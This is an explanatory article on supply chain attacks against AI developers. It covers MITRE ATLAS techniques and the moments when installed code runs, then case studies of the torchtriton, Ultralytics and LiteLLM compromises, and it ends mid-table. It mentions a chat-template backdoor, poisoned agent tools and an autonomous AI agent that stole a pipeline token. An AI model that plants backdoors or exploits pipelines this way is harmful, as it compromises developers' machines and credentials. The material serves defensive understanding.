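# Unsafe code that enters AI development through the supply chain and is run by its users

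## How AI developers come to run other people's code

In a software supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software at its source, or publishes a fake under a convincing name, and waits for people to download and run it. AI developers are exposed to these attacks because they rely on so much that others have made: training libraries, pretrained models, example code and, more recently, tools for AI agents. Using any of these often means running code that the developer did not write and has not read.

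### An ordinary working day

Suppose a developer at a small company is building an assistant that answers questions about the company's documents.

A developer starts by installing a package, which is a bundle of reusable code. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains Python's installation tools, defines a package as a versioned archive file that a user downloads from the internet and installs. The developer types `pip install` and the package's name, and the installer, pip, finds the package in a registry, a public store of packages, and downloads it. For Python the registry is usually PyPI (the Python Package Index), while JavaScript developers use one called npm. Anyone can open an account on either and publish packages. Most packages also need other packages, called dependencies, and pip downloads those too, along with whatever they need in turn, so a developer who asks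 for one package may well receive dozens.

Next she needs a language model. Training one from scratch would cost far too much, so she downloads one from a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. The core of the download is the weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights do nothing by themselves, but some of the file formats that store them can also carry instructions, and the same folder may hold settings, templates and Python scripts. Any such file or bundle that passes from one developer to another is called an artifact.

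To see how others have adapted the same model, she opens a notebook somebody posted online. A notebook is a document that mixes explanations with cells of code, which the reader runs one after another with a key press. The cells can do anything a program can, including running operating system commands.

In the afternoon she connects the model to an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as one that searches files or one that sends email. She finds a tool on a public list and adds it. Many such tools come as MCP servers, programs that follow a shared standard (the Model Context Protocol) for connecting tools to agents.

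Before going home, the developer saves her work to the company's code repository. That starts the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes the company's software. The pipeline installs all the packages again on its own machine, with nobody watching. To do its job, it holds tokens, which are secret strings that let anyone who has them act as a given account without a password. Her laptop holds some too. A thief who gets a token for publishing packages can add malicious code to those packages, so one successful attack can make another possible.

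Nothing she did was unusual, and at every step somebody else's code had a chance to run.

### Getting in and getting run

MITRE ATLAS (2020) is a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains it and wants defenders to use it to rehearse attacks as well as look them up (MITRE, 2026). The catalog sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. Two techniques in the July 2026 edition of its data file together cover most of what could have gone wrong in the developer's day.

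AI Supply Chain Compromise, numbered AML.T0010, belongs to the tactic Initial Access, in which the attacker gains a first foothold. Here the attacker does so by compromising "the unique portions of the AI supply chain". The subtypes differ by what the attacker tampers with:

- Hardware (AML.T0010.000), such as the specialized chips on which models run.
- AI software (AML.T0010.001): frameworks for building models, programs for running them, and the dependencies of either. Configuration files and example notebooks fall here too.
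- Data (AML.T0010.002), where the attacker may poison a training set, corrupt its labels or hide ordinary malware in it.
- Model (AML.T0010.003), usually an open model that the victim downloads and adapts.
- Container registry (AML.T0010.004), a store of container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs. The attacker overwrites an image and keeps its name.
- AI agent tool (AML.T0010.005), which MITRE added in March 2026. Thousands of MCP servers are publicly available, often without safeguards.

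User Execution, AML.T0011, belongs to the tactic Execution, in which the attacker gets code to run on a local or remote machine. The attacker relies on a user to "load, execute, interpret, or otherwise use a malicious or unsafe artifact". It has four subtypes:

- Unsafe AI artifacts (AML.T0011.000), chiefly models and the files bundled with them.
- Malicious package (AML.T0011.001), which does its harm when a user imports it and may otherwise work as expected.
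- Poisoned AI agent tool (AML.T0011.002), which the victim sets off while working with an agent.
- Malicious link (AML.T0011.003), which leads to code running after the victim clicks on it.

MITRE also grades how far each technique has got in practice. It rates hardware tampering as only "feasible", and container registries and malicious links as "demonstrated". It rates the other seven subtypes as "realized", meaning attackers have used them in real incidents.

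An attack of this kind works only if malicious code, such as a tampered package on a registry, reaches a developer who then runs it. In ATLAS's case study of a shared notebook, these are separate steps. The attacker writes a notebook with malicious code disguised inside it, or in files that it downloads, then posts it publicly or sends it to people. The victim opens it in Google Colab, a service for running notebooks online. This is the supply chain compromise, and the victim has not yet lost anything. The victim then connects a Google Drive, accepting a pop-up warning that the notebook's code will be able to modify files there. Once the victim runs the malicious cells, the code can search the Drive for saved models and open a web address that gives the attacker access to every file on the Drive.

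MITRE does not always apply the pairing. Its record of the 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, lists data collection directly after the tampered package, although the package's code must have run in between.

ATLAS took the idea of user execution from ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalog of attacks on computer systems, where it is numbered T1204. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2018) describes attackers who depend on specific actions by a user, such as opening a malicious document or pasting a command from a fake CAPTCHA. The technique belongs to the tactic Execution and frequently follows soon after Initial Access. ATLAS's version began as a near copy. MITRE D3FEND's *User Execution*, part of a companion catalog of defenses, keeps an older wording of it, which is almost the ATT&CK text with one added sentence about users who inadvertently run unsafe code from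 a supply chain compromise. In ATLAS's July 2026 data file, only the malicious link subtype has a cross-reference to T1204, and the main User Execution entry, AML.T0011, has none.

A closer match for packages is Malicious Library (T1204.005), which MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025) added as a subtype in May 2025. It covers people who install a malicious library from PyPI, npm or a public code repository, so the attacker does not have to break in. The general counterpart of AML.T0010 is MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise*, which has a subtype for tampering with dependencies and development tools.

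Malicious Library is about *installing* a package, while ATLAS's Malicious Package is about *importing* one, which means loading it into a running program. The difference matters in practice because either act can run the attacker's code.

### The moments at which foreign code can run

Installing a package with pip can run code as well as copy files. According to PyPA's *Secure installs*, pip does not check for remote tampering by default, and using it "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The risk during installation comes from source packages, which pip may have to build on the user's machine, and building them can run a set-up script. Pre-built packages are safer to install. *Use “pip install” safely* explains that pip just unpacks them and moves the files into place, so nothing in them can run until later.

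An npm package can include a script that runs automatically after installation. Microsoft (2026) described 33 malicious npm packages that used this feature and posed as companies' internal software. Microsoft attributes them all to one operator using three accounts. When a developer installed one of the packages, its script contacted the attacker's server, saved a second program in a temporary folder and started it as a separate process. The second program collected information about the developer's machine and sent out credentials.

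Turning off install scripts would have stopped that script from running, but it would not have stopped `checkout-mobile-bnpl`, another malicious npm package, which has no install script. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found that the infection starts when a developer runs the single line of code that the package's instructions give for loading it. The package then downloads malware for Windows, Linux or macOS. If a defender blocks the web addresses it uses, it can assemble the malware from records in the domain name system instead.

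A Python package has a third opportunity to run code if its installation adds a start-up hook, a file that Python processes every time it starts. According to the documentation of Python's *site* module, executable lines in such files run whether or not a program uses the package, unless the user disables the mechanism.

Models bring similar risks. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Artifacts*, malicious content in an artifact can run through bundled scripts and notebooks or through unsafe file formats such as pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Just loading a pickle file can run functions its author chose.

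| Moment | The user's act | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Gives an install command | A source package's set-up code, or an npm install script |
| Import | Runs a program that loads the package | Code inside the package |
| Python start-up | Starts any Python program at all | A start-up hook that a package left behind |
| Model load | Opens a downloaded model | Functions named in a pickle file, or Python code from the model's folder |
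| Script launched by hand | Runs a script or notebook cell that came with a download | The script or cell itself |
| Inference request | Sends the model a prompt | Templates and processing logic bundled with the model |
| Agent's tool call | Gives an agent a task | The tool's own code |

Some of these acts make it much clearer than others that code will run. Somebody who launches a script knows it will. Somebody who opens a model probably thinks of it as opening a file, and somebody who starts Python for an unrelated task has no reason to think of a package installed last week. The acts can also come long after the download, so a user who tests a new package by installing it and watching for trouble can miss unsafe code.

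The last two rows, on inference requests and agents' tool calls, need qualification. An inference request is a single use of a trained model, such as asking it a question, and the logic it triggers often changes only the text the model receives. An agent's tool call may run code on the user's machine, but if someone else hosts the tool as a service, the code runs on the host's machine and the user's side receives only the responses. Those responses can still mislead the agent into calling other tools.

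### What changed in July 2026

Inference requests would not have fit the older ATLAS text. MITRE D3FEND's *Unsafe AI Artifacts* preserves that earlier wording, about artifacts that do harm "when executed". The danger it describes is serialization, which means saving a model to a file that a program can later load. Without proper checks, loading such a file can run an attacker's code.

On July 31, 2026, MITRE widened the entry to define an unsafe artifact as one that has a harmful effect when a victim loads, executes or interprets it, or uses it for inference. MITRE also added components that the old text left out, namely prompt and chat templates, configuration, the data a model needs to split text into tokens, and the logic that processes inputs and outputs. An artifact no longer has to exploit a software flaw to qualify. It can use the software's intended features to alter the model's input,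 its answers, how safely it behaves or what an agent does. On the same day, MITRE revised the parent entry, User Execution, whose result may now be "host code execution or malicious AI behavior".

MITRE also added a case study that day in which researchers left a model's weights unchanged but planted a backdoor in its chat template, which formats conversations as text for the model. That work probably prompted the revision, since the old definition didn't clearly cover this kind of backdoor.

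There is a good argument for the wider definition, because the victim downloads and trusts the same kind of bundle whichever part of it the attacker has altered. But the two outcomes call for different defenses. Code that runs on the host, the computer that installs or loads the bundle, can read files and steal tokens directly. Isolating that computer limits the damage but does little about a model that gives subtly wrong answers. The focus here is mainly on code run on the host, and altered model behavior is covered where it affects that, for instance when it leads an agent to run something.

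### Who counts as the user

The user who runs the unsafe code is often a machine, though in the notebook case it was a person. ATLAS's entry on container registries covers build pipelines that pull an attacker's image automatically, as well as people who pull it themselves. In the case study behind that entry, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries exposed on the internet. About 70% had access controls loose enough to let outsiders write to them, and the images the researchers retrieved contained 1,453 distinct AI models. An attacker could have replaced an image under its existing name and waited for pipelines to pull it. The researchers did not do this, and their findings do not show how many attackers did, if any.

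Cloud services can also run other people's unsafe code. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, registered abandoned account names on Hugging Face and uploaded malicious models under the old model names. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed some models by name alone, and deploying one of these gave the researchers control of the environment that served it. ATLAS classes this as User Execution and describes the party deploying the model as "a user or service".

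ATLAS is less clear about agents, the newest case. Its entry on poisoned tools still describes the human as invoking the tool through the agent, but the agent often chooses which tool to call and when. An agent with access to a command line can also install packages, load models and launch scripts, so it can perform every act in the table without asking anyone. It therefore makes most sense to define the user as whoever or whatever performs the act that runs the code. This affects which precautions can work. Colab's pop-up gives a person a chance to stop and look at the code, which nobody gets when a build pipeline installs packages overnight.

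## PyTorch nightly in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

PyTorch comes as a stable release, which most people install, and as nightly builds, which are test versions for developers who want new features early. In the last week of 2022, anyone who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux also installed a fake package containing an attacker's program. Two years later something similar happened to users of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, but in that case the attacker altered the real package.

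### A familiar name on the wrong index

The nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own package index on the project's website, not on PyPI. As the blog post *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* explains, the command for installing a nightly build used pip's `--extra-index-url` option to add that index to the search. The option leaves PyPI in place, so pip had two places to look for every package and no rule about which index each package belonged to.

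The attacker could exploit this without breaking into anything:

1. Nobody had registered the name torchtriton on PyPI. The attacker claimed it and uploaded a package with the same functions as the real one, plus a malicious program.
2. A developer asked pip for the nightly build, which listed torchtriton as a dependency.
3. Pip found a torchtriton in both places and installed the one from PyPI.
4. Later, some code on the developer's machine imported the package, and the malicious program ran.

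This is called dependency confusion. The third step worked because PyPI takes precedence over PyTorch's own index, according to the notice PyTorch (2022) published on December 31. *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, from Packagist, the main PHP registry, describes the more general trick, in which the attacker gives the fake package a higher version number than the real one. Dependency confusion was well known by December 2022. Packagist recounts that the researcher Alex Birsan had already used it to get code running inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, by publishing packages under the names of their internal ones.

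The attack is hard to notice because the developer follows PyTorch's own instructions and never types the name of the fake package.

### What the program took, and from whom

The program collected the machine's name, the username, the current folder, the network's name servers and all the environment variables, which are settings passed to programs and often include developers' tokens. It also read the list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the first 1,000 files in the home folder and everything in the folder for SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other machines. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, but keys and tokens are far smaller than that. It then sent out the data disguised as lookups in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones.

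PyTorch called these lookups encrypted, but Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos said the data was merely scrambled. Anyone who had recorded the traffic along the way could easily decode it, he said in Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*. If he is right, the victims' keys may have reached people other than the attacker.

Installing the nightly build put the program on the disk but did not start it. According to PyTorch, it ran only when the triton package was imported, which "requires explicit code to do and is not PyTorch's default behavior". In the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a user asked whether a plain `import torch` would have started the program, and the reply repeated that sentence. So some people who installed the fake package probably never ran it.

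Computing's *PyTorch admins warn of malicious 'torchtriton' dependency* reports more than 2,300 downloads in the week before January 1, 2023, a figure SC Media credits to the news site BleepingComputer. Computing writes of 2,300 developers, but downloads don't correspond to developers one for one. Many PyPI mirrors, which are copies of the registry, automatically download every new package, sometimes more than once, as a participant pointed out in *liteLLM compromised?*, a later discussion on the Python forum. The number of people who lost data is unknown and could be far below 2,300. Stable releases did not include the fake package, and Ducklin guessed that most PyTorch users had escaped because they did not use nightly builds or were on vacation. Ducklin still suggested that anyone who had worked with nightly builds over the holidays replace their SSH keys.

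### Research or theft

The person who uploaded torchtriton said it was research. They wrote on its PyPI page that it was not the real torchtriton and was there "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". In a notice on the web domain that received the data, they promised to delete the data after identifying and warning the vulnerable companies.

TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reprints a longer statement that the uploader gave to BleepingComputer. The uploader said that in earlier tests, a machine's name, username and current folder had often not been enough to identify the company it belonged to, so this time the program sent more data. The uploader called that decision wrong, apologized, and claimed to have deleted all the data, reported the problem to Facebook on December 29 and offered to hand over the package name. The uploader also argued that someone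 who wanted to profit would have sold the data and reported nothing.

Some experts accepted this explanation and called PyTorch's warning a false alarm. Others pointed out that private keys and password files are not needed to identify a company, that the program used known tricks to avoid running on the virtual machines analysts use, and that its author had obscured its code. Dark Reading notes that attackers had posed as researchers before.

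The reports to Facebook and other companies' bug bounty programs, if they happened as described, make simple theft less likely. But the package had been available since December 25, four days before the reported date of the warning to Facebook, and it was taking people's keys throughout. Victims had to replace those keys whatever the uploader intended, because they couldn't check that the data had been deleted.

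PyTorch learned of the fake package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on December 30. It withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the name to PyTorch. It also renamed its own package to pytorch-triton, and this time registered the name on PyPI with a dummy package so that nobody else could claim it.

### Clean source, altered package

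Ultralytics makes the YOLO family of models, which find and classify objects in images. Its Python package had about 60 million downloads by December 2024. Other projects build on it, including popular add-ons for ComfyUI, a program for generating images.

Anyone could read the source code of Ultralytics on GitHub, but people who install a package usually get a file that a build pipeline has assembled from the source and uploaded to PyPI. Nothing forces that file to match the source. An attacker who can interfere between the two can therefore change what everyone installs without touching the reviewed code. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that this happened to Ultralytics, with malicious code in the files on PyPI but not in the public GitHub repository.

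The attack exploited a mistake in how the Ultralytics pipeline handled changes proposed by strangers. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, and the project's pipeline often tests the proposal automatically. GitHub normally runs these tests without access to the project's secrets. A project can instead choose the `pull_request_target` trigger, which gives the run the project's own privileges and is dangerous if the run uses anything the stranger wrote. Ultralytics had a workflow (a set of pipeline instructions) that used this trigger and inserted the name of the stranger's branch (the proposed copy of the code) into a system command.

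On December 4, 2024, a GitHub user called openimbot opened two draft pull requests whose branch names were commands. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the commands downloaded and ran a script. The project's pipeline ran the commands when it processed the pull requests, so the script could run without the project accepting either request.

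The script tampered with the pipeline's cache, which stores files between runs to save time. When Ultralytics next made a release, its legitimate publishing workflow restored the tampered files, built them into the package and uploaded the result as version 8.3.41.

Ultralytics should have been able to avoid this. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the researcher Adnan Khan had already reported the same kind of weakness to the project. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), the written version of a PyCon US conference talk, says that Ultralytics patched the flaw in August 2024 but accidentally reintroduced it ten days after publishing its advisory.

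### Four bad versions in four days

The code added to version 8.3.41 ran when a program created a YOLO model, which is the first thing most users of the library do. It checked the type of computer and, on suitable Linux and Mac machines, downloaded XMRig, a program that uses the machine's processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. A new function named `safe_run` started the miner and deleted its file from the disk. The code did not download the miner on Windows, which ComfyUI took as a sign that the attacker was targeting servers.

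Mining is hard to hide because it uses so much computing power. One user reported 100% processor use, and Google Colab banned some users for "suspected abusive activity" when the miner started in their notebooks. According to *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), people discovered the attack when they noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub.

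Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that a release meant to fix the problem was also compromised. This was evidently 8.3.42, which came from the same pipeline. Users who updated promptly would have installed the miner again. According to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, Ultralytics founder Glenn Jocher then confirmed that the injection seemed to be in the publishing workflow and stopped automatic releases. Ultralytics released two clean versions, 8.3.43 on December 5 and 8.3.44 the next day.

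Early on December 7, two more malicious versions appeared.

| Version | How it reached PyPI | What set off the added code | What the code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's own pipeline, using tampered files | Creating a YOLO model | Ran a miner on Linux and Mac |
| 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 | Ultralytics released them | No malicious code | Nothing |
| 8.3.45 | The attacker uploaded it directly | Importing the package | Sent out environment variables and a list of files |
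| 8.3.46 | The attacker uploaded it directly | Importing the package | Ran a miner on Linux |

The attacker had version 8.3.45 send its data to a public web service that stored only the first 100 requests for each address. Anyone who knew the addresses could view the stored requests, and Schulz and colleagues did. The address for Linux machines had filled up in 43 seconds and the one for Macs in 70. Each machine sent two requests, so the 200 stored requests came from about 100 runs of the malicious code in under two minutes. The service discarded later requests, so these records don't show how far the package spread.

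Most of these machines were automated systems that installed the newest Ultralytics and imported it minutes after its release, when it was the middle of the night for some of their owners. Of the 196 requests that were still there, 94 came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline service, and 91 from containers. Only five came from machines outside both containers and the cloud services that the researchers identified. Build pipelines often keep tokens in their environment variables, so this version may have done more harm than the miners. Schulz and colleagues think the attacker used it to survey the victims before releasing 8.3.46 for Linux only.

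### What the publishing records showed

Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, which lets a named pipeline upload to PyPI without a stored key. Files published this way carried attestations, which are signed statements of which pipeline built them. Together, these let investigators work out how each pair of versions reached PyPI.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators traced the Ultralytics attacks. Attestations for versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 showed that the project's real workflow had published them, so the malicious code must have been in the source or been added during the build. The source was clean, and investigators traced the problem to the build's cache. The later two versions had no attestations, and the source repository showed no activity when they were released. Someone had uploaded them with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked after the first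 attack and that was still available to the pipeline. The token may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing.

Some reports differ from PyPI's, which is more reliable because PyPI had the upload records. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* states that the pipeline used a stored token for the December 4 release too, and Schulz and colleagues thought the attacker might have taken over Jocher's PyPI account.

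The attestations on the infected packages from December 4 were genuine and correctly identified the pipeline that built the files, but the pipeline had used tampered material. An installer that required attestations would have rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. PyPI expects such checks to make attacks with stolen tokens less effective once installation tools adopt them, but that expectation does not extend to attacks that tamper with the build, as this one did.

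A careful user could have detected the fake torchtriton more easily than the altered Ultralytics. The fake torchtriton came from the wrong index, and its PyPI page stated that it was not the real package. The altered Ultralytics had the right name and came from the right registry, and its first two versions came from the right publisher. Reading the source on GitHub would have falsely reassured users. To protect themselves, they would have had to compare that source with the installed package, which hardly anyone does, or wait a few days before installing new releases.

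### What changed, and what lasted

PyTorch's remedy of registering its own names on PyPI was already common practice. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread mentions that NVIDIA does the same. This protects only the names that somebody has thought to register. Companies were still registering names one at a time in October 2025, when a package called `bytedxperf-gpt-triton` appeared on PyPI (2025) with a description calling it a placeholder against dependency confusion. A company is safer pointing pip at a single private index that holds its internal packages and passes on requests for public ones, so that pip never chooses between two sources.

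*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposed a more general fix less than two months after the PyTorch attack. A package's owner would be able to declare which copies on other indexes belong to the same project, and an installer could then refuse to mix unrelated packages that share a name. Python's developers accepted the proposal provisionally. According to the acceptance message in the discussion of *PEP 708*, the proposal sets out how to publish this information but does not require installers to use it, so it can succeed only if an installer such as pip makes it work. It was still provisional in February 2026.

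After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI opened tracking issues for two changes. The first would detect tokens that a project no longer uses because it has moved to Trusted Publishing, so that they can be revoked. The second would warn projects that had set up a protected publishing environment on GitHub but had not configured PyPI to require it. PyPI also advised projects to avoid `pull_request_target` and shared caches when building releases, and to check their workflows with zizmor, a free tool that looks for such mistakes. Separately, PyPI (2024) had introduced a quarantine, which lets its administrators make a suspicious project hard to install while they investigate.

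Most projects have not followed the advice. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* reports on a May 2026 zizmor scan of the public repositories behind PyPI packages. About 56,000 of them used the standard GitHub workflow step for publishing to PyPI, and only 22% of those had moved to Trusted Publishing. The other 44,000 or so still stored a long-lived token of the kind that let the attacker back into Ultralytics. The scan also found 1,348 repositories with both a dangerous trigger and a cache that outsiders might be able to poison, the combination that made the December 4 attack possible. That number is an upper limit because zizmor reads only the workflow files and does not check for protections enabled in a project's GitHub settings.

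Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes fixing four bugs in how zizmor handled workflow files that reuse parts of themselves. One of the bugs could make zizmor crash or point to the wrong line.

Publicity about attacks seems to help for a while. In scans of PyPI's most critical packages reported in the talk, the number of problems fell by about 15% between April 6 and April 28, 2026, a period with well-publicized attacks. The number had stopped falling by May 11, after two quieter weeks.

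In May 2026, attackers used almost the same route against the Python packages mistralai and guardrails-ai. A workflow ran a stranger's code, which poisoned a cache that the publishing workflow later restored. This time the code took the short-lived publishing credential from the running pipeline's memory, so the attackers did not need an old token. The talk lists six attacks since late 2024 that put a malicious package on PyPI. Ultralytics was one, and the other five happened between March and May 2026.

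## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, through one interface. Each company has its own request format, but a developer who uses LiteLLM writes the request once and can switch models by changing a name. People install the package 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole keys and passwords.

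Machines that run LiteLLM are good targets for stealing API keys, the tokens a program must send to use a provider's model, which show whose account to charge. Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a central server that passes on requests from all their applications and holds a key for each provider. An attacker who gets into that server therefore finds more credentials than on a typical application's host, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

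### From a security scanner to PyPI

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the compromise to late February. An autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a Trivy workflow that used `pull_request_target`, the same trigger as in the Ultralytics attack, and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, so an intruder with an old credential that still worked may have been able to collect the new ones. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used access that remained after the replacement to publish a malicious Trivy release. SOCRadar treats the agent and the group as separate, whereas Snyk counts the agent as part of the group's campaign.

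TeamPCP also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that a project's owner can move to different code, so a pipeline that selected an older, trusted version by its tag could get malicious code on the next run.

The altered Trivy collected secrets from the pipelines that ran it, and TeamPCP used those secrets to break into more projects. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the group began republishing dozens of npm packages with malicious code on March 20, altered tools from the security company Checkmarx on March 23, and compromised LiteLLM on March 24.

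LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in their own pipeline:

- It installed whatever version of Trivy was newest.
- All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could see secrets that only the publishing step needed.
- The token for publishing to PyPI was a long-lived one, stored in an environment variable.

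Fixing either of the first two would probably have kept the token from the attackers. A short-lived token would have given them much less time to use it, and LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing for that reason.

The security company CloudSEK reported that LiteLLM's poisoned build had published the malicious versions to PyPI, while LiteLLM found that the attackers had uploaded them directly. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts describe different stages of the same attack. The evidence favors a direct upload. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, LiteLLM found nothing malicious in its main source code, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, also describes a token exposed through Trivy and then two uploads. The last two malicious versions of Ultralytics reached PyPI in much the same way.

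### One module, then every Python program

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. The attackers had hidden malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, the module that runs LiteLLM as a gateway, and the code ran when a program imported that module. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models would have installed the malicious code without running it.

Thirteen minutes later the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8, which removed that limit. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it contained the same altered module plus a new file, `litellm_init.pth`. The code in this file ran whenever Python started.

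Python looks for files ending in `.pth` in the folder where it keeps installed packages. Most lines in these files are the names of other folders to search for code, but Python executes any line that begins with the word `import`, as Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. Because Python allows several statements on one line, separated by semicolons, such a line can also run any other code. The line in `litellm_init.pth` started a second copy of Python and passed it the rest of the malicious program in encoded form.

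PyTorch users often save model weights in files that also end in `.pth`, but these files are unrelated to start-up hooks. A weights file does nothing until a program loads it.

Running an unrelated script or opening a code editor that uses Python in the background was enough to trigger the hook in version 1.82.8.

Reports disagree about when the malware ran. PyPI describes it as running on installation, and OSV as running when a program imports any part of the package. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by an AI company that had installed 1.82.8, argues that the hook ran during installation because pip is a Python program. This is probably slightly wrong, because pip has already started by the time it writes the hook to disk, so the hook would normally run the next time Python starts. The difference matters little in practice, since a build pipeline that installs packages usually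 starts Python again within seconds.

Python's developers have since decided to retire this use of `.pth` files. PEP 829, a Python Enhancement Proposal, deprecates executable lines in these files for three years and then disallows them. Python 3.15 introduces a replacement, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, in which a package that needs to run code at start-up lists it in a separate `.start` file. The change should make start-up code easier to find, since it will no longer sit in a file meant for folder names, but it won't stop an attacker who can publish under a trusted name, because a malicious package could still include a `.start` file.

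### What the code took

The program searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, Git credentials, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied the environment variables, including any API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. On cloud machines it also requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider, which it could use to fetch secrets from Amazon's online service for storing them. This meant it could steal passwords even from a company that had followed the usual advice to keep them off the disk.

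The malware encrypted all the data it collected so that only the attackers could decrypt it, then sent it to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own, which the attackers had registered the day before. Someone who recorded the traffic could not tell what data had been stolen, unlike in the torchtriton attack.

The program then installed a background service called "System Telemetry Service", which stayed in place even if the user uninstalled LiteLLM. The service checked a server every five minutes for further programs to run. When Snyk looked, the server was returning only links to YouTube videos, but the attackers could have replaced them with malware at any time.

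The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, which companies use to run containers across a group of machines called a cluster. If it found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and to start a container with full privileges on each machine. From there it would install the same background service. Whether this worked depended on the token's permissions.

### The crash that exposed it

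Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, was one of the malware's victims and the first person to report it to PyPI. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8, Cursor, a code editor open on his laptop, started an MCP server that needed LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest version.

Because of a mistake by the attackers, each new copy of Python ran their hook and started another copy, creating what programmers call a fork bomb. McMahon saw about 11,000 processes and forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09. The malware had created the file for its background service two minutes earlier but had not yet written anything into it.

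FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as he looked for the cause. The agent was wrong at first, telling him that the suspicious command was "not malware" and suggesting that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the hook in the LiteLLM package. He had it download a fresh copy into an isolated container, which confirmed at 11:58 that PyPI was still distributing the file. He then wrote to PyPI and LiteLLM, and FutureSearch published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) within minutes.

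The attackers tried to suppress the public report on GitHub. According to Snyk, they posted 88 comments under it from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds, starting at 12:44. They also used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report as "not planned".

### Counting the downloads

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Snyk put it at about three hours.

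PyPI's figures are the most reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. FutureSearch's 46 minutes end at 11:25, but its own engineer downloaded the malicious package from PyPI 33 minutes later. PyPI's timings fit his account. It received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the first upload, at 11:58, when McMahon wrote. The quarantine came 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload, at about 13:11.

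The two download counts are compatible because FutureSearch's count covers roughly the first third of the exposure period, when a little under 40% of the downloads took place.

PyPI also used its count to estimate how many users had left themselves open to the attack:

1. At 15 to 20 million installs a week, LiteLLM averages about 1,700 a minute.
2. The exposure lasted 152 minutes, which gives about 258,000 installs of all versions.
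3. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 of those, or about 46%.

PyPI rounds this to between 40% and 50% and concludes that these installs had no pinned version and took the newest. The estimate is rough because it applies a weekly average to a few hours on a Tuesday, when traffic may well have been higher.

The number of people who lost data is harder to estimate, for the same reasons as with torchtriton. FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program imported the gateway module. It treats each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as a separate infected environment, which is too high a count if any were made by mirrors or repeated in the same environment.

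### Fixing the version

Many people, including McMahon, got LiteLLM because something else they installed depended on it. FutureSearch checked all 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency and found that 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

| What the package asked for | Packages | Would accept 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
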